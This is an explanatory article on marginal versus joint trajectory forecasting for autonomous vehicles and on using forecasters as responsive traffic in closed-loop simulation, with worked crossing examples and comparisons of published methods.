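# Joint and marginal trajectory prediction, and using forecasters as traffic in closed-loop tests of autonomous vehicles

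## Traffic forecasters and closed-loop simulators

A trajectory forecaster is a model that takes a map and the recent motion of the road users in a scene, and outputs paths they might follow over the next few seconds. Autonomous vehicles need these forecasts to plan their own paths, because whether a plan is safe depends on where other road users will be. Developers also use forecasters to generate traffic in simulators. The simulator repeatedly queries the forecaster, each time moving the simulated cars a short way along their forecast paths. The developer places an autonomous vehicle's driving software (the vehicle under test) in this traffic and watches what happens. Researchers built forecasters for planning, and simulation has additional requirements.

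### What goes in and what comes out

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset, published by the robotaxi company Waymo, contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities. The researchers searched a much larger collection of recorded drives for moments when road users affect one another, such as merges and unprotected turns. In one example, a car waits to pull out into the street until an oncoming car has begun to turn off it.

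Cars, cyclists and pedestrians count as agents. The data give each visible agent's position, heading, size and velocity ten times a second. They also include traffic light states and a map, which shows lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges and crosswalks as lines and outlines. Waymo's software computed the agents' tracks after the drives, using the whole recording, so they are cleaner than the tracks a car has while driving.

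A forecaster gets 1.1 seconds of recorded motion (11 observations) and has to forecast the next 8 seconds. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* benchmark, it forecasts up to eight agents, each scored separately. According to *MotionLM* (2023), it must give six paths per agent, with a likelihood for each. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* benchmark, it forecasts two interacting agents together, giving up to six pairs of paths and a confidence for each pair. Each path has 16 positions, one every half second. The scoring uses the confidences only to rank the forecasts, and they need not sum to 1, so they must be converted into probabilities before anyone can use them to draw a future at random.

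A forecaster predicts several paths because a single history can lead to several different futures. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this multimodality. Each distinct future is a mode. The usual example is a car at a junction that may turn left, go straight on or turn right, but two modes can also follow the same line on the map and differ only in timing.

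Every worked example here uses the same scene. Two cars, A and B, approach a crossing without traffic lights, A from the south and B from the west. Both are going straight on, and their paths meet at one point, so one must yield. Each car has two modes, "goes first" and "yields", which differ only in timing. A forecaster can output these modes for each car separately (a marginal forecast) or output whole scenes that contain both cars (a joint forecast). In some examples the forecaster drives both cars, and in others A is the vehicle under test.

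### Why the traffic has to respond

*On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) points out that testing on real roads is still the industry standard, but that it is expensive and slow, and tests can't be repeated exactly. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company flags poor driving in its real trips, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the improvements in the simulator before deploying them. Waymo also uses simulation to examine what would have happened if its vehicle had acted differently, for example whether it could safely have driven on in a situation where it yielded.

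That example shows why a recording is not enough. If A yielded, the recording shows how B moved when A let it through, but not what B would have done if A had driven on. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) uses the term pose divergence for the difference in the autonomous vehicle's position, heading or speed between the log and the simulation. Any change to the driving software that is worth testing will cause pose divergence.

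### Replayed traffic

In log replay, every other agent repeats its recorded motion, whatever the vehicle under test does. Suppose the recording shows A, the vehicle under test, reaching the crossing point after 3 seconds and B, having slowed to let A through, after 5 (all figures for this scene are invented). If new software makes A more cautious, so that it also arrives after 5 seconds, the replayed B drives into it. Montali and colleagues say that such agents make real drivers seem much more aggressive than they are, because nothing can make the agents leave their route.

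In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving systems through 55 reconstructed scenes, with both replayed and responsive traffic, for 656 paired episodes in all. Under replay, between 39 and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, and in most of these the tested system was not at fault. Of the not-at-fault collisions, 98% were rear-end crashes, and only 6% came after hard braking by the tested car. With responsive traffic, the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision fell from 195 to 9.

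Collisions that were the tested system's own fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues say in their summary that replay under-counts these collisions, but the difference is within statistical noise, so the evidence for that half of the claim is weak. The ranking of the four systems also stayed the same, although systems ranked next to each other were too close to separate. Developers may therefore lose little by using replay to get a rough ordering, but it gives a badly wrong answer about how often the vehicle crashes and why.

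The responsive cars in this experiment followed their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, braked according to a car-following rule, and later returned to their recorded timetables. Li and colleagues did not test whether this behavior resembles real driving. The result shows how much damage it does when traffic never brakes, but little about what good traffic would look like.

Replay is still used for good reasons. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built on replay, lists two advantages, that recorded paths are real human paths and that every run is reproducible. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among responsive agents but deliberately tests it against replayed ones, because a poor score among responsive agents could be caused by the traffic model rather than the model being tested.

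### Rule-based traffic

The oldest way to make simulated cars respond is to write down a rule. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways.

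$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable braking rate, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, and $s^*$ the desired gap to the car ahead. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the speed multiplied by a time headway $T$, and a term that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards $v_0$, and the last one brakes it.

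In an invented example, a car travels at 10 m/s with $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $v_0$ = 15 m/s and $a$ = 1 m/s². Its desired gap behind a leader at the same speed is 17 m. If another car cuts in at that speed and leaves only 10 m, the formula gives a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², and the car drops back until there is room again. It responds this way every time, whoever cuts in. Montali and colleagues call such agents "overly accommodating and reactive", and a pushy vehicle under test would look better among them than it should.

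IDM traffic is too accommodating in a lane, but at the crossing the same formula makes it close to the opposite. B has no car ahead in its own lane, so $s$ is very large and the braking term vanishes. B then accelerates towards its desired speed regardless of A, at least until A is in B's lane. Treiber and colleagues wrote the rule for a single freeway lane, and it has no term for cross traffic. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this behaviour in *nuPlan-R*. At a junction in their tests, an IDM car always forced its right of way, whereas their learned agent yielded.

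### Learned traffic

A learned agent gets its behaviour from recordings instead of a formula. It is judged on realism, which Montali and colleagues define as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. That distribution includes careless and distracted driving, so traffic that never causes a close call is unrealistic.

Peng and colleagues give the most direct comparison between rules and learning. They took nuPlan, a planning benchmark whose traffic runs on IDM, and replaced the agents that interact most with the tested vehicle by a learned model. The learned traffic came much closer to the recordings in how often cars get within a few seconds of colliding. It also left the road more often: 4.79% against zero for IDM. (The recordings themselves show 4.36%, so much of that figure may come from the data.)

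The change of traffic also changed which driving software scored best. On the harder of the two test sets, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses IDM internally, fell from 75.2 to 67.3 points out of 100. PlanTF, a planner that learned from human driving, rose from 60.3 to 73.4 and overtook it. Most of the learned planners gained points, while the rule-based ones lost points. Peng and colleagues plausibly infer that the simplified traffic had favored rule-based planners.

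The human drivers' recorded paths are a useful check because they should score well in good simulated traffic. They scored 68.8 among IDM cars and 85.9 among the learned ones. Some of that gain could arise because the agents that the learned model does not control replay their recordings, which naturally fit the recorded human path.

### Three tasks that look alike

Forecasting, planning and simulation all produce future positions of road users, and a model for one of them can be made to do another's work. Their aims differ, and so does the way people test them. In an open-loop test, the model makes its forecast once and the tester compares it with the recording; no error in the forecast affects what the model receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the agents, and the scene that results is the model's next input. Montali and colleagues compare the tasks along these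 lines:

| Task | What the model outputs | Usual test | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Positions, headings and velocities of many agents over the coming seconds | Open loop | Closeness to the recorded motion, with all plausible modes covered |
| Planning | A path or control commands for one vehicle, within what that vehicle can physically do | Closed loop | Safety, comfort, progress |
| Simulation | The next state of every agent, step after step | Closed loop | The same distribution of behaviour as real traffic |

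A forecaster that predicts six possible futures for a car scores well if one of them is close to what the car actually does, but a simulator has to pick one future and continue from it. Simulated drivers should also be exactly as courteous as real drivers, whereas designers can make a planner as courteous as they like.

### Turning a forecaster into a traffic agent

The conversion takes only a few lines:

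1. Take the last 1.1 seconds of motion for all agents, and the map.
2. Query the forecaster for the next 8 seconds.
3. Choose one mode for each agent, or one joint future for the whole scene.
4. Move the agents along the chosen paths for a short time, the re-query interval. Over the same interval, let the vehicle under test move as its own software decides.
5. Add the new positions to the history, drop the oldest ones, and go back to step 2.

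A rollout is one complete simulated run. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic, a rollout lasts 8 seconds, or 80 time steps of 0.1 s, and includes up to 128 agents. If the simulator queries the forecaster at every time step, it uses only the first 0.1 s of each 8-second forecast and discards the rest. One of the baselines that Montali and colleagues tested follows each forecast for five time steps, which makes 16 queries per rollout. They tried two versions of step 3, one that always takes the most likely path and one that draws a path at random according to its likelihood. Skipping step 5, so that one forecast covers the full 8 seconds, gives an open-loop rollout, which the challenge forbids because agents couldn't respond to anything that happens during the run.

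The challenge also prescribes how the traffic and the vehicle under test fit together. If $o_t$ stands for the state of the scene at step $t$, every step must split into two factors:

$$q(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi\left(o_t^{\text{vehicle}} \mid o_{<t}\right)\; q\left(o_t^{\text{traffic}} \mid o_{<t}\right)$$

Each factor depends on everything that has happened so far, but not on the other's next step. If the vehicle under test swerves, the traffic model can therefore respond only one step later, when the swerve is part of the history. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page justifies this rule on the grounds that the traffic model should in principle still work when a new release of the driving software takes the vehicle's place. The second factor may model the other agents individually or jointly.

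Re-querying a forecaster has become a normal way to simulate traffic. Every method entered in the challenge's first year, 2023, built mainly on forecasting models. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a forecaster learns as a passive observer, so its errors don't affect its later input. Once a simulator re-queries it at every step, the forecaster does the same job as a model trained to imitate drivers, but without the training methods that prepare such a model for its own mistakes.

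At the crossing, two things can go wrong that an open-loop test of one car at a time would never reveal. First, the forecaster may predict futures for A and B that are each sensible alone but don't fit together. If both go first, they collide, and if both yield, neither moves. Second, B may start to yield, then a tenth of a second later get a new forecast in which it goes first, although nothing on the road has changed. Anyone who builds or judges such traffic therefore needs to check whether the agents' futures fit each other and whether each agent's future fits what that agent was doing a moment ago.

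## Deciding between independent and joint forecasts

A marginal forecast can give cars A and B incompatible futures, however accurate it is for each car. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for and, in simulation, on how much of each forecast the cars follow before the next one.

### The two distributions

Let $X$ stand for the recent motion of all $N$ agents, $m$ for the map, and $Y^i$ for the future path of agent $i$. A joint forecast is the distribution

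$$P(Y^1,\dots,Y^N \mid X, m)$$

and one draw from it gives a path for every agent. A marginal forecaster outputs $P(Y^i \mid X, m)$ for each agent. To get a whole scene, the simulator has to draw each agent's path separately, which amounts to sampling from the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(Y^i \mid X, m)$$

The two distributions are equal only if the agents' futures are independent of each other, given the past and the map.

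The same $X$ appears in both formulas. A marginal forecaster can take every agent's past as input, so its forecast for B may well depend on how fast A is approaching. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, include this in their definition: marginal prediction estimates each pedestrian's path individually but still accounts for interactions. According to Rahmani and colleagues, shared context of this kind captures the influence of the other agents, but not the constraint that the futures must fit together. The reason is visible in how A's marginal relates to the joint distribution:

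$$P(Y^A \mid X, m) = \sum_{Y^B} P(Y^A, Y^B \mid X, m)$$

A marginal forecast for A sums over everything B might do and discards how B's futures were paired with A's. The planning paper *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes marginal forecasters as averaging over the other agents' behaviour.

### Right for each car, wrong for the pair

Suppose that in the recordings A goes first half the time and B goes first the other half, and that nothing in the last second of motion indicates which it will be. (The probabilities for this scene are invented.) A perfect marginal forecaster then gives each car a 50% chance of "goes first" and a 50% chance of "yields". Independent draws from it produce this traffic:

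| Outcome | In the recordings | With independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first, B yields | 50% | 25% |
| B goes first, A yields | 50% | 25% |
| Both go first (crash) | 0% | 25% |
| Both yield (stall) | 0% | 25% |

More training data wouldn't help, because each marginal is already exactly right. With these marginals, if both cars go first with probability $c$, then both yield with probability $c$ as well, and each of the sensible outcomes has probability $0.5 - c$. Any $c$ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the marginals unchanged, so they fit traffic that never crashes ($c = 0$) as well as traffic that crashes half the time ($c = 0.5$).

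If a scene has ten such pairs, the chance that a draw contains at least one crash rises to $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. All ten pairs behave sensibly in only about one draw in a thousand.

The problem shrinks when the agents' past motion shows who will go first. If A goes first in 90% of cases, independent draws produce a crash 9% of the time and a stall 9% of the time, and both figures fall to zero as the outcome becomes certain. This may be why the effect in real data is much smaller than 25%. *MotionLM* compares two versions of Waymo's forecaster on pairs of interacting agents: a joint version, in which the agents respond to each other during the forecast, and a marginal version, in which they don't. The forecast paths collided in 4.0% of scenes with the marginal version and 2.9% with the joint version. In one scene, a turning vehicle hits a crossing vehicle in the middle of the junction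 in the marginal forecast, but yields to it in the joint forecast.

Always taking each car's most likely mode, instead of drawing one at random, makes the result depend on tiny errors in the predicted probabilities. If the forecaster gives "goes first" 52% for A and 51% for B, both cars go first and crash in every rollout. If it gives 52% for A and 48% for B, they never crash, but A goes first every time, so the test leaves out the half of real traffic in which B goes first.

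### The growth of combinations

A developer could instead list every combination of the marginal modes and keep the good ones. With $K$ modes for each of $N$ agents, there are $K^N$ combinations. At six modes per agent, two agents have 36 combinations, which are easy to list. Eight agents, the most that Waymo's *Motion Prediction* benchmark requires forecasts for, have $6^8$, or about 1.7 million. For a large simulated scene with 128 agents, the number of combinations has 100 digits.

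Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, ranked combinations by multiplying the agents' probabilities. They limited the computation with a search that extends only the most probable partial combinations, but a forecast still took 31.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 16.3 for the same architecture trained to output whole scenes directly. The ranking is also flawed because multiplying the probabilities treats the agents as independent. At the crossing, all four combinations score 0.25, so the crash ranks equal to the sensible outcomes.

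Joint forecasting is easier than the huge number of possible combinations suggests. Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Transformer*, point out that when many agents interact, few scenes are realistic, and most combinations of marginal forecasts make no sense together. Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone (2022), in *ScePT*, split each scene into small groups of interacting agents and found that fewer than ten joint modes typically held most of a group's probability. A joint forecaster can therefore cover a scene with a handful of samples, provided it has learned which ones. It is less clear what should count as a distinct joint mode. One car at a junction can turn left, go straight on or turn right, but there is no such natural list for eight agents. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists defining joint modes as a challenge in its own right.

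### The case for marginal forecasts

Marginal forecasters are popular partly because they scale well, with the number of forecast paths growing in proportion to the number of agents. Rahmani and colleagues say that single-agent models also need less computation and are simpler to train. They also argue that these models are realistic, because they work with the same information as a vehicle on the road, which must act on what it can observe without access to other drivers' intentions or planned manoeuvres. Real drivers decide separately, so simulating them separately is defensible.

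Marginal forecasts also fit the benchmarks. Ngiam and colleagues say that benchmarks built on per-agent distance errors encourage researchers to forecast each agent's paths separately. When *MotionLM* appeared in 2023, Waymo's leaderboard had 71 published entries for per-agent forecasting and 14 for forecasting pairs of agents. According to Montali and colleagues, most of the forecasters that entrants adapted for that year's simulation challenge were also marginal.

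A joint forecaster is at a disadvantage on a per-agent benchmark. Ngiam and colleagues trained the same architecture in two ways. They trained the marginal version to reduce the error of its best path for each agent separately, and the joint version to reduce the error of its best forecast of the whole scene. For vehicles, the average distance over 8 seconds between the recorded path and the closest of six forecasts was 1.17 m with the marginal version and 1.53 m with the joint one. The joint version did better when they scored whole scenes containing two interacting agents, with an error of 1.72 m, compared with 2.04 m for marginal paths combined into pairs.

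The reversal follows from the scoring. A per-agent score can take A's best path from one forecast scene and B's best path from another. At the crossing, a forecaster can therefore earn a perfect per-agent score without capturing that one car yields if the other goes first. A joint forecaster has to get both cars right in the same scene. Ngiam and colleagues found that the joint version's per-agent error grew with the number of agents forecast, while the marginal version's did not. A joint forecaster's worse per-agent score is thus a weak reason to reject it for simulation. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* similarly notes that a good marginal score doesn't necessarily mean a forecaster is useful for planning.

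For some purposes, though, marginals are all that anyone needs. Suppose a planner wants to know the chance that any agent enters a given space in the next few seconds. If $E_i$ is the event that agent $i$ enters it, then

$$\max_i P(E_i) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one agent enters}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(E_i)$$

and each $P(E_i)$ comes from one agent's marginal alone. If A has a 2% chance of swerving onto a street corner and B has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them does so is between 2% and 3%, however their futures go together.

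The planner has to add the probabilities here, and not treat the agents as independent. Take the chance that some car is on the crossing point at the moment when the first car should reach it. Each car has a 50% chance of being there. Independence gives $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 75%, but the true figure is 100%, because one of the two always goes first. The sum also gives 100%. Adding errs only on the safe side, although with many agents the sum soon passes 100% and stops being informative. (The sum has another use. It is exactly the average number of agents that enter the space, with no assumption about dependence.)

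A more cautious planner can avoid every path that any agent might take. This also works with marginals, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can bring a robot to a standstill when every available plan seems to collide with something. At the crossing, A would always wait for B, even in the half of cases where B was going to yield.

### The case for joint forecasts

Simulated traffic is a whole scene, so what happens between two simulated cars affects everyone around them. Suppose the vehicle under test is following A towards the crossing. If the simulator samples the futures of A and B independently and carries them out in full, the tested vehicle meets a crash in a quarter of its rollouts and a blocked road in another quarter. It then brakes hard in response to events that never happen in the recordings, so a count of its hard braking mostly reflects the sampling method.

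A planner needs forecasts of whole scenes when the best action depends on how others respond. *JPPD* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the planner receives a fixed set of forecast paths for the other road users, or their average, and plans around it. The average can mislead the planner. If B reaches the crossing point after either 3 or 5 seconds (invented figures again), the average forecast puts its arrival at 4 seconds, when B never arrives. *JPPD* instead samples the autonomous vehicle's future and the others' futures together. The vehicle may yield in one sample and pass first in another, and the planner compares these complete scenes.

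However, a joint distribution describes which futures occur together, not which one causes the other. Suppose A's planner chooses the future in which A goes first and B yields. In the recordings, A may have gone first because B was already slowing down, so driving on won't necessarily make B slow down.

*MotionLM* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the two usually move off together, so a forecaster given the rear vehicle's whole future path may predict that the front car will move too. Driving into the space the front car still occupies would then look safe. In Waymo's tests, revealing one agent's whole future raised the main accuracy score for the other agent by 8.2% over the marginal forecast. Revealing only what had already happened at each moment raised it by 3.7%. The larger gain came mostly from predictions that make no sense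 as reactions. For planning, a joint forecast should let agents respond only to the past, even if it scores lower.

Joint training also doesn't guarantee that the agents will have compatible trajectories. When Konstantinidis and colleagues trained their forecaster on whole scenes and changed nothing else, its collision rate fell only from 0.94% to 0.93%, and its other scores got worse. A redesigned output stage reduced the rate to 0.85%. The versions that generated scenes by random sampling had the smallest position errors, but their collision rates of 1.1% to 1.7% were higher than with the recombined marginals. A developer who needs consistent scenes should count the collisions in the output rather than rely on the label "joint".

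### Which forecast for which use

The test is whether the answer depends on two agents' futures at once:

| Use | Forecast needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one car enters a given space | Marginal | Only one agent's future matters |
| Upper limit on the chance that any agent enters it | Marginal | Adding the probabilities is valid under any dependence |
| Planning that relies on another driver's response | Joint, with agents responding only to the past | The plan and the response must belong to the same scene |
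| Simulated traffic with a long re-query interval | Joint | Agents carry out conflicting futures before they can respond |
| Simulated traffic with a short re-query interval | Marginal may be enough | Agents can respond before the conflict becomes a crash |

The last two rows differ because conflicting forecasts do harm only if the agents carry them out. If the simulator runs all 8 seconds of one forecast, two cars that both sampled "goes first" will crash. If it runs only 0.1 seconds, a car at 10 m/s moves one metre, and the next forecast starts from both cars' new positions. Reacting at each step can therefore restore some of the missing correlation.

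*MotionLM* treats the agents' moves within each half-second step as independent, given everything that came before, because real drivers hardly affect each other over such a short time. An unimpaired driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to come off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023), in *Trajeglish*, a traffic model that also works step by step, agree that the dependence within a step is generally weak, but they did find some. In their tests with replayed surrounding traffic, agents that chose their moves last in each step, with the others' moves as input, stayed closer to the recordings than agents that chose first.

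*MotionLM* also tested the effect of longer gaps by varying how often two agents took account of each other during an 8-second forecast. The average distance error was 0.912 m with a single exchange at the start and 0.883 m with an exchange every half second. One exchange per second was enough for nearly all of the improvement. More frequent exchanges also made collisions between the forecast paths rarer. The gain in distance is small, but the average covers thousands of scenes, including many in which the timing of the exchange hardly matters.

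The interval between queries therefore has to be short compared with the time left before the agents' paths meet. If A and B are 3 seconds from the crossing point, a half-second interval allows five more queries before they get there, and a 4-second interval allows none. MTR+++, an entry in Waymo's 2023 simulation challenge, re-queried only every 2 seconds. According to Montali and colleagues, it searched for sets of future paths that don't collide, a sensible precaution when agents follow each forecast for that long. With a short interval, a developer may be able to skip the search, but only if the extra queries settle which car goes first instead of drawing a new answer each time.

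## Building a forecaster whose agents fit together

Some developers keep a marginal forecaster and match up its paths afterwards. Others train a network to output whole scenes at once or build each scene step by step. These methods differ in computing time and in the errors that remain, and each can still mispredict what happens at the crossing where A and B meet.

### Matching separate forecasts

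Multiplying the agents' probabilities ranks a crash equal to a sensible outcome, so anyone who combines marginal modes needs some measure of how well two paths fit together. Luo, Park and colleagues (2022), in *JFP*, train a network to provide one. Their method has four steps:

1. A marginal forecaster gives six candidate paths for each agent, with probabilities.
2. The program links two agents if their most likely paths come close to each other.
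3. For each linked pair, a small network scores all 36 combinations of candidate paths.
4. An algorithm passes information between linked agents for three rounds, combining the scores with the original probabilities, and finds the most probable whole scenes.

The probability of a scene is then

$$P(Y^1,\dots,Y^N \mid X, m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\prod_{i} q(Y^i)\prod_{(i,j)\in G} e^{-E(Y^i,\,Y^j)}$$

Here $q$ is an agent's marginal probability for a path, $G$ is the set of linked pairs, and $E$ is the penalty for a combination of two paths. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The network learns the penalties from recordings by raising the probability of the scene that actually happened.

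At the crossing, all four combinations start with a probability of 25%. In this invented example, the network gives a penalty of 5 to "both go first", a penalty of 3 to "both yield", and no penalty to the two sensible outcomes. The probability of a crash then drops to 0.3% and that of a stall to 2.4%, while each sensible outcome rises to 48.6%.

The number of scores grows with the number of pairs rather than the number of combinations. Even linking every pair of agents in a 128-agent scene would require fewer than 300,000 scores. In Waymo's recordings of two interacting agents, the marginal forecaster's most likely paths overlapped in 6.4% of scenes. Luo and colleagues reduced this to 3.0%, and cut the average position error of the best whole-scene prediction from 1.00 m to 0.87 m.

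Forbidding overlapping paths without changing anything else can make forecasts less accurate. Luo and colleagues tested this on scenes with up to 40 agents. The final position error for pairs of agents rose from 1.00 m to 1.23 m with the ban, but fell to 0.96 m with learned scores. The ban left 0.75 overlaps per scene, slightly fewer than the 0.79 with learned scores.

The crossing example suggests why, since banning "both go first" prevents the crash but adds no information about what drivers do instead. The ban leaves the other three combinations equally likely, so the cars stall a third of the time, and each car goes first in only a third of cases instead of half.

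The learned version's weak point is choosing which agents to link. Suppose A's most likely mode is "yields" and B's is "goes first". If the program compares these two paths moment by moment, it finds that they never come close and leaves the cars unlinked. Their other modes can then combine freely, including in ways that make the cars crash. Linking all the agents still left 0.92 overlaps per scene in the 40-agent scenes. Luo and colleagues suggest that so many links may make the network too complex for the algorithm in step 4.

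A simulator can also search for compatible paths without learning any scores, as MTR+++ did. *BEVTraj* (2025) does this by filling several forecast scenes at once, one agent at a time. It assigns each agent's modes to scenes based on the paths already there. If A goes first in one scene and yields in another, B's "yields" mode is placed in the first scene and its "goes first" mode in the second. With more agents, those placed early restrict the choices for those placed later.

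These methods can only choose among paths that the marginal forecaster has already produced. If B doesn't yield in any of its predicted paths, matching can't add one in which it does. *SHARP* (2026) and *JAM* (2025) therefore feed the marginal modes into a second network, which compares them across agents and outputs new paths for the whole scene.

### Forecasting one driver's reaction to another

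A developer can forecast A first and then predict what B will do given A's path, instead of matching two finished forecasts. M2I, an early forecaster of this type, handles two agents, called the influencer and the reactor. It forecasts several paths for the influencer and several reactions to each path, then keeps the six most likely pairs. Six paths with six reactions each would give 36 pairs to choose from.

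Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, extend the idea to scenes with up to 50 agents. To label their training data, they look for places where the recorded paths of two agents cross within a short time of each other. Whoever gets there first is the influencer. A network learns to predict these labels from the agents' past motion, and the program draws an arrow from each influencer to its reactor. If the arrows form a loop, it deletes the least certain one. It then forecasts the agents in order:

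$$P(Y^1,\dots,Y^N \mid X, m) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P\left(Y^n \mid Y^{\mathrm{pa}(n)}, X, m\right)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(n)$ stands for the agents with an arrow pointing to agent $n$. An agent with no such arrow gets a marginal forecast. FJMP produces six whole scenes directly, so it avoids M2I's growing list of pairs, but it has to wait for each influencer before it can forecast the reactor.

For two cars, picking the wrong influencer shouldn't matter much, because forecasting A and then B given A describes the same joint distribution as forecasting B and then A given B, provided the network has learned both correctly. A missing arrow is worse, because if the network classifies A and B as not interacting, it forecasts them separately, and a quarter of the draws are crashes again. The same can happen when the program deletes an arrow to break a loop, for example at a junction where each of three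 drivers waits for the next.

B's forecast also depends on A's whole future path, so B may start braking at 1 second because A will speed up at 2 seconds. *MotionLM* describes this as a problem for planning.

Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues compared FJMP with a version of the same network that has no arrows in *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*. On Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded traffic, the arrows reduced the final error of the best scene from 2.13 m to 2.01 m, and the share of forecast scenes containing a collision from 2.8% to 2.5%. But when they weighted the scenes by forecast probability, the collision rate was higher with arrows, at 2.9% against 2.5%. On INTERACTION, another driving dataset, the version with arrows had a slightly larger position error. Ordering the agents therefore helps in some tests, but only slightly.

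### Training on whole scenes

A network can also output all the agents' paths together, as a fixed number of scenes, usually six. Each scene contains one path per agent, so A's first path goes with B's first path, A's second with B's second, and so on. For this grouping to be meaningful, the training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, has to depend on which paths share a scene.

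Let $\hat Y^i_k$ be the path of agent $i$ in forecast scene $k$, and let $\ell$ measure its distance from the recorded path $Y^i$. The marginal and joint versions of Scene Transformer, by Ngiam and colleagues, differ only in where the minimum comes:

$$L_{\text{agent}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{k}\, \ell\left(\hat Y^i_k, Y^i\right), \qquad L_{\text{scene}} = \min_{k}\,\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(\hat Y^i_k, Y^i\right)$$

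Researchers call both losses "winner-takes-all" because only the forecast closest to what actually happened counts toward the loss, so training doesn't correct the others. The per-agent loss selects the closest forecast for each agent separately, while the scene loss selects one forecast of the whole scene for all agents together.

Suppose the recording shows A going first and B yielding, and a path with the wrong mode costs 10 (an invented figure). Two forecasters each output two scenes:

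| Forecast scenes | Per-agent loss | Scene loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Both go first" and "both yield" | 0 | 10 |
| "A first, B yields" and "B first, A yields" | 0 | 0 |

Like a per-agent score, the per-agent loss can mix paths from different scenes, so it produces no correction. Training with the scene loss pushes the network toward the second pair of scenes.

Ngiam and colleagues showed in 2021 that forecasts of whole scenes become more accurate when the training loss takes the minimum error over joint forecasts instead of separately for each agent. For vehicles, the share of scenes in which no forecast came near the recording for both agents fell from 54% to 49%. The comparison was fair to the marginal version because they gave it the six most probable of its 36 pairs of paths. Luo and colleagues later counted how often the most likely paths of two interacting agents overlapped, and found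 9.1% for the marginal version and 4.6% for the joint version.

Marginal forecasters have improved since then. MultiPath++, the one that Luo and colleagues started from, had a position error of 1.00 m for whole scenes, almost as good as the 0.97 m of Scene Transformer's joint version, but its overlap rate of 6.4% was clearly higher. So a better marginal forecaster can remove most of the difference in position error, but less of the difference in overlap rate.

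A scene loss works best when the whole scene has few possible outcomes. If one crossing has two possible outcomes, two scenes cover them. Three such crossings have eight possible combinations of outcomes, more than six scenes can cover, even if the traffic at each crossing has no effect on the others. This may explain why, in Luo and colleagues' tests with up to 40 agents, the joint version of Scene Transformer had a larger average error for pairs of agents than the marginal version (0.56 m against 0.49 m), even though it produced about half as many overlaps per scene (0.83 against 1.60).

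Another problem is that training corrects only the winning scene, so the other five can be absurd. A simulator that picks one of the six at random will sometimes send its traffic along an absurd path.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate*, choose the winning scene slightly differently, by adding up the agents' errors at the end of their paths, and then correct every path in that scene along its full length. They report a significantly lower collision rate than with SIMPL, the marginal forecaster they started from. Konstantinidis and colleagues, who used the same forecaster and dataset, found almost no change from a scene loss alone. Wang and colleagues also gave each scene its own output network, which may explain some of the difference. The size of such a gain also depends on how the baseline combines its marginal paths,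 since combining them carelessly leaves more collisions to remove.

Running one of these networks is fairly fast, because it forecasts all the agents in a single pass. Scene Transformer took 52 milliseconds for 32 agents and 175 for 128, without any optimization for speed. At 175 milliseconds per pass, querying the network for every tenth of a second of an 8-second rollout would take 14 seconds of computing.

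### Drawing a hidden variable

With a scene loss, the developer fixes the number of scenes in advance, whereas a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) can produce as many as needed. For each scene, the CVAE draws new random numbers, called latent variables, and a network combines them with the map and the past motion to produce the scene.

During training, one part of the network sees the recorded future and compresses it into latent variables, from which the decoder has to reconstruct the scene. A second part has to predict the distribution of these variables from the past alone. The loss is

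$$L = L_{\text{reg}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ measures the error of the reconstructed scene and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two distributions. In use there is no recorded future, so the latent variables come from the second part.

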